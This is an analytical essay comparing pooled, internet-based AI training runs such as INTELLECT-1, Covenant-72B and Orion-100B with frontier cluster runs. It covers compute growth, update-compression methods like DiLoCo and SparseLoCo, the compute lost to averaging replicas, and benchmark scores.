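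Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When xAI decided to rent out its Colossus 1 data centre, Anthropic took all of it, agreeing to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as the hypothetical 1 per cent pool.

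Better methods won't necessarily help pools catch up either. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that improves pooled training, if it beats what they already use. For example, a method that let volunteers train a model twice as large over slow links might also help a company connect its own distant data centres.

### Where more hardware might come from

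Still, the comparisons above may underestimate how much hardware a pool could attract. Training networks can pay contributors, whereas Folding@home relied on volunteers. They also need fewer contributors, because a single server with modern AI chips can do the work of hundreds of gaming cards. And running a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs its owner little more than the electricity, so the owner might accept much less than the market price.

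There is some evidence of spare capacity. Epoch AI says that the large data centres it tracks typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. This doesn't mean that 20 to 40 per cent of the chips are free, since chips under repair can't train anything and others may be idle for only a few minutes between jobs. But if even 1 per cent of the world's chips were idle and available at any moment, they would be enough for the 4e26 FLOP run calculated above.

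Reinforcement learning may make scattered chips more useful for post-training. Much of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately, somewhat like Folding@home's simulations. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. But a strong model still has to be pretrained before this work can begin.

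Older chips are probably the most promising source of hardware for pooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chip sales gives a likely lifespan of three to six years, so many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 should leave their original data centres between 2028 and 2031. A tenth of them could perform about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days if pools obtained them, ten times Grok 4's compute. That would still be a fortieth of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible for a single run by 2030.

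Pools would also have to compete for these chips. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done significant research on decentralized training, partly because the methods can put older hardware back to use. Old chips are also expensive to run. If a pool used as much power per unit of computing speed as OpenAI's data centres did in 2025, two million H100-equivalents would need about 2.2 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of that year.

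## Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

If pooled runs were growing 20-fold a year, the largest should have reached at least 1.2e24 FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest known completed run produced Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8e23 FLOP and came out in March. Frontier runs kept growing, and the gap between the largest known runs of each kind widened from about 600-fold in late 2024 to about 2,100-fold in December 2026.

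### The runs so far

The last column of the table shows how many times larger the biggest known training run was at the time. For late 2024, that run is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of pooled training, lists Llama 3.1's training data as 15 trillion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives 3.6e25 FLOP. From July 2025 until September 2026, the biggest known run is Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP.

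| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Who could join | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 14 servers, 112 H100s | Approved providers | 600× |
| Pluralis 8B | By end of 2025 | 8 billion | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pluralis 7.5B | By end of 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Volunteers' machines | Volunteers | – |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion of a planned 20 trillion | 2.9e23 | – | Approved providers | 1,700× |
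| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 16.9 peers on average, each with at least 8 B200s | Anyone with the hardware | 1,000× |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6e20 | 48 A100s | Closed test | 760,000× |

Important data for Pluralis are missing. Epoch AI lists the 8-billion-parameter model among runs that span 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, but gives no token count for either model. The 8-billion-parameter model would need 1.25 trillion tokens to reach even the bottom of that range.

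### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's run is the best documented of the early ones. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that thirty providers in five countries supplied servers with eight H100s each. To join, contributors had to rent H100s through the company's platform, as Tom's Guide explained at the time in *Is this the future of AI?* New servers usually arrived every few days, and the others stopped training while each new one downloaded a copy of the model, which could take up to an hour.

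The run used 112 chips only at its peak. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* shows that it started with 4 servers and grew to 14 over its 42 days. Its 6e22 FLOP averages out to 1.65e16 FLOP per second. At the 36 to 41 per cent utilisation that Jaghouar and colleagues measured, that would have kept only 40 to 46 H100s busy on average, or between five and six servers.

Meta trained Llama on 16,000 H100s, roughly 370 times that average, and ran them 1.7 times as long at about the same utilisation. Together, the differences in chip count and duration account for the whole 600-fold gap between INTELLECT-1 and Llama. INTELLECT-1 was small because few people contributed servers, and only for a short time. The slow links had little effect on its size.

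### How Consilience ended

Nous Research planned a Consilience run ten times the size of Covenant-72B's, but the checkpoint that outside researchers later tested had been trained on only 6 per cent of the planned tokens.

Nous Research closed this phase and, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, described the run as a test that had verified training over internet links at large scale. The company said it would move "from provability to performance" by training several new models in parallel. The change may have been partly due to the checkpoint's test scores, which were below INTELLECT-1's despite nearly five times the compute. Training several models at once divides the available hardware between them, which makes a new size record less likely.

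It is unclear whether the Consilience run is over. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) still called it ongoing in *Covenant-72B*, although the checkpoint they tested came from what they called the first run. Nobody has published a Consilience model trained on close to the planned 20 trillion tokens.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI ran its project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO. The run started on 12 September 2025 with a target of 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. Unlike the two earlier projects, it let anyone join without approval. Software scored each peer's updates and selected updates from up to 20 peers per round to use in training. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run.

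Although anyone could join, only about 24 peers were active at a typical moment, and the software accepted updates from 16.9 on average. Partway through, participation fell so low that the team had to extend its training schedule to reach the token target. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* describes the contributors as anonymous miners on home internet connections. A good home connection can reach the link speeds that Lidin and colleagues assumed, but hardly any home has a server with eight B200s. Renting one costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report from a rival Bittensor project.

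The run's length can be estimated from its settings. In each round, a peer trained for 20 minutes on 30 batches of 192 text sequences, each with 2,048 tokens. With 16.9 peers, that is about 199 million tokens a round. Exchanging updates took another 70 seconds. At that pace, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days, so the earliest possible finish was the start of December 2025. The real finish was probably later, because Covenant AI reported crashes and peers falling out of step. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* announced the end of pretraining before the team published its results on 10 March 2026.

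At $50 an hour, 81 days cost each peer about $97,000. The accepted work cost about $1.6 million in total, a very small budget by the standards of frontier training.

The same settings imply that Templar, the Covenant AI network that ran the project, did about 7e16 FLOP per second of useful work. Epoch AI's figure is 9e17, but at that speed the whole run would have taken six days. The lower figure is more believable, and it fits better with Epoch AI's 30- to 3,000-fold range for future growth. With that figure, Folding@home's peak was about 35 times as fast as Templar, rather than 2.7 times.

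The number of tokens is an estimate too. Peers send only their updates, so Covenant AI has to use each peer's hardware and the time allowed to infer how much text the peer has processed. Covenant AI said it usually notices when a peer speeds up. An error of 10 or 20 per cent in the token count wouldn't change any of the comparisons below.

### Why parameter records mislead

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, has trained a larger model than any of these, if size means parameters. Cruz presents Orion-100B as the largest pretraining run yet conducted over the open internet. It has 100 billion parameters, against Covenant-72B's 72 billion. But the run lasted about two days, on 48 A100 chips (an Nvidia model older than the H100), before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. By then the model had seen 1.1 billion tokens, so its training compute was:

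6 × 100 billion × 1.1 billion = 6.6e20 FLOP

Orion-100B used about 1/90 of INTELLECT-1's compute and less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did.

Cruz calls the run a demonstration that the system works rather than an attempt to train a complete model. It is useful as a demonstration because Macrocosmos used ordinary links to train a model too large for any one of the chips, but it isn't evidence that pooled training compute is growing.

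Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token make the problem worse. Bittensor's next planned model has about 110 billion parameters but uses only 7.3 billion per token, according to *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll's copy of the model's description. Training it would take about a tenth of the compute needed to train Covenant-72B on the same amount of text, even though it has about 50% more parameters.

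### Growth since INTELLECT-1

From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the record for pooled training compute rose from 6e22 to 4.8e23 FLOP, or eightfold. About 15 months passed between the two publications. The yearly growth rate is therefore:

8^(12/15) = 5.3

This is about the frontier's own rate, and far below 20. But the answer changes a lot with the choice of dates:

| Growth measured from INTELLECT-1 to | Rise | Months | Growth per year |
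|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of Covenant-72B | 8× | 15 | 5.3× |
| The earliest date Covenant-72B could have finished | 8× | 12 | 8× |
| December 2026, with Covenant-72B still the record | 8× | 24 | 2.8× |
| Consilience, if Nous Research had completed it by the end of 2025 | 80× | 13 | 57× |

A curve through two points fits them exactly, so the fit doesn't show how far the next run might fall from the curve. The last row shows how much a single project can matter. If Nous Research had carried out its plan, the record would have been well ahead of the 20-fold trend.

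The two data points are still enough to reject growth of 20-fold a year over this period. At that rate, an eightfold rise takes a little over eight months, but Covenant AI didn't start training until about nine months after Prime Intellect had finished. Starting from INTELLECT-1, a 20-fold trend would have put the record at 2.5e24 FLOP by March 2026, five times the actual record at that point. By December it would have reached 2.4e25 FLOP, which is 50 times the actual record and slightly more than GPT-4 took.

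These estimates are of little use for predicting a catch-up date. If the frontier grows fivefold a year and the gap is 1,000-fold, pooled growth of eightfold a year would close the gap in about 15 years. At 5.3-fold, closing it would take more than a century, and at 2.8-fold it would never close.

Part of the slowdown was predictable. INTELLECT-1 was ten times the size of the model in Prime Intellect's previous research, and a tenfold jump from a billion parameters is easy. Epoch AI's growth rate since 2020 includes many such jumps, most of them made before 2024.

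The gap has more than tripled since 2024 by either of two estimates. In the first, the frontier grew about 28-fold, from Llama's 3.6e25 FLOP to the nearly 1e27 reported for GPT-6 Astra, while the pooled record rose eightfold. The second assumes that undisclosed runs kept the frontier growing exactly fivefold a year, passing through Grok 4's level in July 2025. The gap would then have been about 3,000-fold in late 2024 and would be 10,000-fold now.

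The gap narrowed for a while. No known frontier run beat Grok 4 between July 2025 and September 2026, and by the spring of 2026 the pooled record had moved from Consilience to Covenant-72B, which reduced the gap from 1,700 to about 1,000.

### Announced and finished

A larger pooled run was supposed to follow within weeks. On 10 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor, sold about $10 million of its currency, TAO, and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network from the centre. TAO lost at least a fifth of its value within hours, according to BlockEden.xyz. Because the network pays contributors in TAO, the fall also reduced the value of their pay.

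Steeves rebuilt the project under the name Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion parameters. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* described a plan to scale from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion, 100 billion and then a trillion. BlockEden.xyz reported a date of mid-to-late May 2026 and a timeline of about four weeks.

That schedule was never realistic for a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. Even with no more training text than Covenant-72B, such a model would take 6.6e24 FLOP to train. Finishing in four weeks would require 2.7e18 useful FLOP per second, about 40 times what Covenant AI's network had achieved and more than the peak speed of Folding@home. A model that used only a small fraction of its parameters for each token would need much less, but it would also be a much smaller step up in compute.

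By August, the project had finished a model with 8.6 billion parameters, called Teutonic-I. Its contributors competed instead of averaging their updates. Each took the current best model, trained it further in whatever way they liked and submitted the result. If the new version predicted text clearly better, it replaced the current best. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 of these contests over 70 days, of which challengers won 203.

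Steeves argued that this would scale better than Covenant AI's method, which had required everyone to use similar hardware. The contest lets people with different machines take part, and it rewards better data as well as more computing power. But each new version builds only on the winner's training, so if every challenge took about the same compute, more than nine tenths of it went into models that the contest discarded. The size of each step also depends on how much computing power one contestant can afford.

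Dendrite Holdings gives no total for the tokens or FLOP used to train the winning model. To match Covenant-72B's training compute, Teutonic-I's chain of winning models would have needed about 9.2 trillion tokens in 70 days. That would take about 200 H100s running continuously at 40 per cent utilisation, so Teutonic-I could conceivably hold the record for compute, but nothing published shows that it does.

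The later steps were still plans. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reported preparations for a 24-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers several times. Training of the 110-billion-parameter model had not begun when greyAll posted its description, because the weights were still random. No finished trillion-parameter model had appeared by early December 2026.

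CrowdGPT, a project for volunteers with ordinary computers, is at an even earlier stage. Its first model has about 658 million parameters, and CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes it as ready for training but not yet trained. Training it on a trillion tokens, as many as INTELLECT-1 used, would take about 4e21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of Covenant-72B's compute. Matching Covenant-72B's compute would take 120 trillion tokens, eight times what Meta used for Llama. This model can't set a record, but the project may provide useful evidence of how many volunteers will sign up.

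### What happened outside the pools

Prime Intellect, the first company to hold the record, has since trained a major model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster, as Epoch AI notes. After INTELLECT-1, the company had talked of expanding its global network until it reached frontier sizes, but its next model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), used scattered machines only for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI finds INTELLECT-3 encouraging because a successful larger run prepares the way for a pooled one. That may be right, since INTELLECT-3 was a post-training run, and generating answers is the part of post-training that scattered machines do best. But Prime Intellect chose a single cluster when it wanted a stronger model, despite having more experience with pooled training than almost anyone. That fits the argument that anyone who can pay for enough chips does better to keep them together.

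Marin offers a different comparison. It is an open project that began at Stanford University, and it publishes its code, data recipes and training logs as it goes. In September 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives a plan of 18 trillion tokens. The training compute would be:

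6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion = 2.5e24 FLOP

Marin's planned total is five times Covenant-72B's and comes from a single gift. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, expected pretraining to finish on 1 December. By 5 December there was no public confirmation that it had, so Marin can't yet be counted as a completed run.

The plan still shows how little hardware would have been enough to beat the pooled record. Doing 2.5e24 FLOP in the 90 days between the launch and the planned finish takes about 1,100 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation. That is $4 million of computing at the roughly $15,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025. A run of 2.4e25 FLOP, enough to return to the 20-fold trend, would take about 9,300 H100s for 100 days and cost about $38 million.

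The start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by 2025, so in principle they could have afforded either run. The world's stock of chips may well limit pooled training later, but it can't explain why the record hasn't changed since March 2026. Covenant AI had trouble keeping 20 servers in its pool, so it was far from running out of chips to recruit.

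## How much compute is lost as more machines join

Covenant AI's run combined updates from at most 20 peers at a time. One per cent of the AI chips that existed in late 2025 would be enough for a run nearly as large as Grok 4's, but pooling them would take almost 9,000 such peers. Adding peers wastes compute because chips sit idle while machines exchange updates, and because the methods that make these exchanges rarer and smaller reduce how much the model learns from each FLOP.

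Without those methods, slow links would rule out all but small models. Epoch AI calculates how large a model could be if every exchange had to finish within ten minutes on a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. If half the time goes to sending and half to receiving, and each parameter takes 32 bits, the limit is:

60 million × 600 seconds / 2 / 32 = 560 million parameters

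Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million. Even at that size, the chips would sit idle for ten minutes after every training step, which normally takes seconds.

### Exchanging updates less often

INTELLECT-1 used a method called DiLoCo, which lets replicas train separately for many steps. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round as follows:

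1. Every replica starts with a copy of the shared model.
2. Each replica trains on its own slice of the data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from those of the shared model. The difference records everything it changed during the H steps.
4. The replicas average their differences.
5. An "outer" update moves the shared model in the direction of the average, and every replica copies the result.

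The outer update also uses momentum, a fading memory of earlier averages, so that changes which keep pointing the same way build up. If Δ is the average difference and v the memory, the update is:

v ← βv + Δ

shared model ← shared model − α(Δ + βv)

Here α sets the size of the update and β sets how slowly the memory fades. Momentum clearly lowers the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and got a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it.

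Exchanging updates once every H steps divides the traffic by H. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo can use an H of 500 with only a small loss in performance. But that isn't enough for a very large model on a home connection. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the exchanges would still take ten years, down from 5,000.

### Sending smaller updates

Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's separate training but shrinks the updates. Each peer divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It rounds each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The peer also has to send each number's position in the block, which takes 12 bits because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. Compared with sending every number at 32 bits, the saving is:

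(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

Covenant AI compressed its updates 146-fold, and most of the remaining data gave the positions of the values it sent. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect encoding would need 7.36 bits per position, which would raise the compression to about 219-fold, but they found that approaching this limit added too much overhead.

Each peer stores whatever it doesn't send. Before the next selection, it multiplies the stored amount by 0.95 and adds its new difference. Small changes that keep recurring can therefore add up until they are large enough to send. This is called error feedback, and in SparseLoCo it replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum.

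With this memory, discarding most of the update does little harm. In the 512-million-parameter tests, with exchanges every 15 steps, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent about 3 per cent of the numbers, and 2.74 at the 1.6 per cent that Covenant AI later used. Sending a random 3 per cent gave a much higher loss of 2.98.

Sarfi and colleagues found no difference between 2-bit and full-precision values, but the loss jumped to 4.79 with 1 bit, so there is little left to gain from coarser rounding.

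### What the links had to carry

Covenant-72B's peers spent 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of training, so they were training 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1's peers were training about 82 per cent of the time, on a model a seventh of the size.

Lidin and colleagues report these times for peers that download at no more than 500 megabits per second and upload at no more than 110. Those speeds don't fit the other numbers. An update to a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes when it uses 14 bits for one parameter in every 64. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Each peer also has to download every other peer's update, which with 20 peers is about 37 gigabytes, or ten minutes at 500 megabits per second.

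Lidin and colleagues state the speed limit per peer, and Sarfi and colleagues describe it as the most they observed at a single test peer. Their 12-second exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model is also too short for that speed, since at the same compression the upload alone would take 16 seconds. The speeds would make more sense if they applied to each chip. A peer has eight chips, and each needs only its own eighth of the update, so eight links of that speed could do the uploading and downloading in about 90 seconds.

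The discrepancy matters for anyone hoping to join from home, because a peer that really had a 500-megabit connection would need over 12 minutes for each exchange, and its chips would be training only 62 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B is good evidence that pooled training works at several gigabits per second, but weaker evidence that it works over a home connection.

The downloads also grow with the pool, because each new peer adds 2 gigabytes to what every other peer must fetch. At 500 megabits per second, downloading would take as long as the 20 minutes of training once the pool had about 39 peers. At 4 gigabits per second, the pool would reach that point at about 300 peers. With 10,000 peers, each would have to download 20 terabytes per exchange, which would take 11 hours at that speed.

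A central server could solve this problem by averaging the updates and sending every peer a single result. The result would be larger than one peer's update, because different peers select different numbers, but never larger than the full model, however many peers there are. At 8 bits per parameter, the full model is 72 gigabytes, about as much as 37 separate updates. The server would still have to receive 20 terabytes from 10,000 peers, but a project could divide that work among many servers.

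Another option is to stop requiring all replicas to agree exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces full synchronization with partial mixing between workers, and does some of this mixing while they train. Its experiments use models with up to about a billion parameters.

### The cost of averaging many replicas

Even with instant links, averaging would waste compute. Between exchanges, several replicas may learn the same thing from different text, and averaging their updates counts it only once. The replicas also drift apart, so some of their changes cancel out when averaged. Both problems get worse with more replicas.

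Charles and colleagues measured the effect in models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, trained with one, two, four or eight replicas on the same total amount of text. To convert a higher loss into wasted compute, we need to know how quickly loss falls as training grows. With one replica, they found:

loss = 18.363 × N^(−0.0961)

N is the number of parameters. They gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, and loss falls as compute to the power of −0.048. Making up for a 2 per cent higher loss therefore takes about 1.5 times as much compute. At 550 million parameters, that is almost exactly the difference between one replica and eight:

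(2.698 / 2.645)^(2 / 0.0961) = 1.5

This matches the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI gives for going from one replica to eight. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much compute as centralized training. It doesn't show the calculation, but a power law that gives 1.5 for eight replicas also gives six for 10,000. If M replicas need M^k times as much compute, then 8^k = 1.5, so k is 0.195, and 10,000^0.195 = 6.0.

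The result depends heavily on model size. The table shows the results of the same method for several models that Charles and colleagues trained.

| Parameters | Loss, 1 replica | Loss, 8 replicas | Compute penalty at 8 | Extended to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.162 | 3.265 | 1.9× | 19× |
| 180 million | 2.943 | 3.019 | 1.7× | 10× |
| 550 million | 2.645 | 2.698 | 1.5× | 6× |
| 1.3 billion | 2.451 | 2.493 | 1.4× | 5× |
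| 2.4 billion | 2.317 | 2.351 | 1.35× | 4× |

Larger models lose less compute, which is encouraging for pooled training because frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any of these. But the trend may not continue. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using at most four replicas. Their fitted curves imply that training with four replicas should have reached a lower loss than ordinary training by 10 billion parameters. Instead, its loss was still 0.29 per cent higher, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. They had predicted the training settings for these two models rather than tuning them, so the comparison is less reliable than the others.

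The last column is a very long extrapolation. The data cover three doublings, from one to eight replicas, and reaching 10,000 takes about ten more. Sarfi and colleagues went two doublings further, to 32 replicas, with a 512-million-parameter model. The next table converts their losses into compute penalties relative to ordinary training, using the rate at which loss fell in Charles and colleagues' ordinary runs. For SparseLoCo, it uses whichever compression level gave the lowest loss.

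| Method | Steps between exchanges | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 15 | 1.7× | 1.9× | 2.7× |
| DiLoCo | 50 | 2.5× | 3.9× | 6.0× |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| SparseLoCo | 50 | 2.0× | 2.3× | 4.2× |

Epoch AI's rule would give a penalty of 2.0 at 32 replicas, close to the SparseLoCo result with frequent exchanges. But with 50 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo already has the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI expects at 10,000 replicas. So the penalty depends on how long the replicas train between exchanges as well as on how many there are, and slow links tend to make a pool exchange less often.

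These small experiments probably exaggerate the problem for large runs. The 512-million-parameter model trained for only 2,445 steps, so replicas that exchanged updates every 50 steps did so about 49 times, compared with roughly 5,500 times for Covenant-72B's peers. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and 50 steps between exchanges, the penalty was only about 1.2 for SparseLoCo and 1.3 for DiLoCo.

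The two sets of results suggest to me that the compute penalty would be well below a factor of two for a large model with 20 replicas, but could be anywhere from small to crippling for one with thousands.

The amount of text the replicas can usefully process at once also grows more slowly than their number. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best total batch grows as the number of replicas to the power of 0.34, so going from one replica to 10,000 would raise it only 23-fold. Each replica would then process about 1/440 as much text per step as a single replica training alone, which might be too little work for its chips to run efficiently. If each replica kept a large batch instead, the run would get through its text in far fewer steps and learn less from it.

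One per cent of the late-2025 chip stock could perform 4e26 FLOP. If the penalty were sixfold, that would train a model about as well as 7e25 FLOP in a single cluster, which is still more than three times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Splitting one model across machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require every peer to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos's short demonstration run, Orion-100B, instead split the model by layers, as Long had proposed. Cruz reports that the company divided the model's 90 layers into 16 stages, each on a separate A100. Each stage had three copies, for a total of 48 chips in five US data centres, and the software could send work through whichever copies were available.

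During training, each stage constantly passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next, so compressing them matters even more than compressing updates. Macrocosmos trained the model to compress activations to 1/64 of their usual width between stages, which cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the machines' median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, a transfer then took about 0.02 seconds instead of 1.3. The machines also computed while they sent data.

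Utilisation averaged 30.8 per cent, and Cruz puts the speed at about 65 per cent of what the same chips would achieve in a single cluster. These figures seem to cover only the training phases. The three copies also paused to synchronize for about 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training. With those pauses included, the speed would be about 53 per cent of the single cluster's.

Synchronizing less often would reduce the pauses. The copies synchronized after about 10 steps, and Cruz calculates that waiting for 100 would keep the machines training 97.8 per cent of the time. He expects no effect on quality. That may be true for three copies, but Sarfi and colleagues' small model did worse with eight copies when DiLoCo synchronized them less often. Its loss was 2.76 when they synchronized every 15 steps and 2.87 when they synchronized every 100.

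Cruz also argues that the design is cheap. Renting 16 scattered A100s costs about $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for a Covenant-72B peer, but the Covenant peer does more work in that hour. The table compares the two by applying C = 6ND to the text each one processed, with an allowance for the pauses.

| | One Orion-100B replica | One Covenant-72B peer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 16 A100s | 8 B200s |
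| Price per hour | $20 | $50 |
| Useful FLOP per second | 1.5e15 | 4.0e15 |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.7e17 | 2.9e17 |

Orion is cheaper to join than the other pool, but slightly more expensive per unit of training. Both pools cost more per unit of training than a large company pays. OpenAI spent roughly $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent in 2025. At 30 per cent utilisation, that buys about 6.3e17 FLOP per dollar, more than twice as much as in either pool. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, which would narrow the difference somewhat.

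Scattered chips that run at 53 per cent of a cluster's speed can still be worth using if they cost at least 47 per cent less than the same chips in a cluster. Cruz hopes to rent machines at discounts of up to 90 per cent, which their owners can reclaim at short notice. Orion-100B didn't test this, because Macrocosmos chose its machines partly for their reliability.

The strongest argument for splitting the model across machines is that it lets a pool grow. If 10,000 machines formed replicas of 16 machines each, there would be only 625 replicas to average, and Epoch AI's power law would give a penalty of 3.5 instead of 6. Splitting the model slows training, which would cancel out most of that saving, but each machine would also exchange only a sixteenth of the model, with a sixteenth as many peers. For a 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo's compression, each machine's downloads would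 fall from 20 terabytes per exchange to about 77 gigabytes.

Nobody has shown that the two kinds of compression work together. Macrocosmos left SparseLoCo out of Orion-100B because researchers had not studied how it would interact with compressed activations.

### Slow and unreliable machines

In ordinary DiLoCo, every replica has to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their version, developed at Google, divides the model into 24 fragments, and each replica sends one fragment per step to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed once a single replica has sent its fragment, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text and sends back the merged fragment while training continues.

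In one test, eight replicas ran on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest at least 18 per cent behind the fastest. When the synchronizer waited for every replica, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Waiting for only one replica raised this to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the short wait kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

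Douillard and colleagues also simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. With eight separate replicas, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work. With conventional training, it spent 58 per cent, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The 5-billion-parameter models they trained with each method under these conditions had almost identical text scores, 69.8 and 69.7.

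Pools would benefit from the method tested in another of their experiments, which let extra machines join a run whenever they were free. The run trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four replicas, rising at times to 16. The extra machines cut training time by 38 per cent with no loss of quality, compared with 20 per cent when they were added to conventional training.

Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method outside simulations, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was multi-site training by one company, but a well-connected contributor to a pool could plausibly get the same link speeds.

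Still, Google's results are more encouraging for companies than for pools. The loss from averaging depends on the number of replicas, not the number of chips, and Google's simulated system put 150,000 chips in each of its eight replicas. A company with two giant data centres needs only two replicas. In Charles and colleagues' experiments at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training. A pool of small servers would need thousands of replicas to provide the same computing power.

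### How far the known methods reach

Epoch AI concludes that pooled training at frontier scale is probably feasible. But its worked example, which improves on INTELLECT-1's methods, reaches only 1.5e25 FLOP, about 30 times less than Grok 4 used.

The example also overstates the saving from compression. Epoch AI counts an eightfold saving from sending a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits instead of all of them at 8. But the position of each number sent must be sent too, which takes at least 3.2 bits on average when a quarter are sent. Including those bits reduces the saving to about 4.4-fold and the increase in compute from 64-fold to about 20-fold.

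Covenant AI's compression, however, goes much further than Epoch AI assumed. Its updates use 0.22 bits per parameter, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1, making them 37 times smaller for a model of the same size. By Epoch AI's reasoning, that would allow 1,300 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 8e25 FLOP. Exchanging updates while training continues would quadruple that to about 3e26 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4. This assumes that peers could train for 100 steps between exchanges, as in INTELLECT-1, rather than 30, as in Covenant-72B, and it leaves out the growing downloads.

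The number of peers now looks like a bigger obstacle than the size of each update. At the speed Covenant-72B's peers achieved, a 100-day run of 1.5e25 FLOP would need about 430 peers, and a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would need about 14,000. Larger peers would reduce those numbers, but only by moving the chips back into data centres.

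## Does equal compute mean equal capability?

Training compute is a poor guide to how capable a model trained over the internet will be. Consilience used much more training compute than INTELLECT-1, but it did worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models.

The table adds Covenant-72B and three models trained on ordinary clusters: two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. The compute figures come from C = 6ND. MMLU is a knowledge test with four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

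| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pool | 6e22 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Cluster | 8.4e22 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | Pool | 2.9e23 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Pool | 4.8e23 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| K2 | Cluster | 5.5e23 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Cluster | 8.4e23 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

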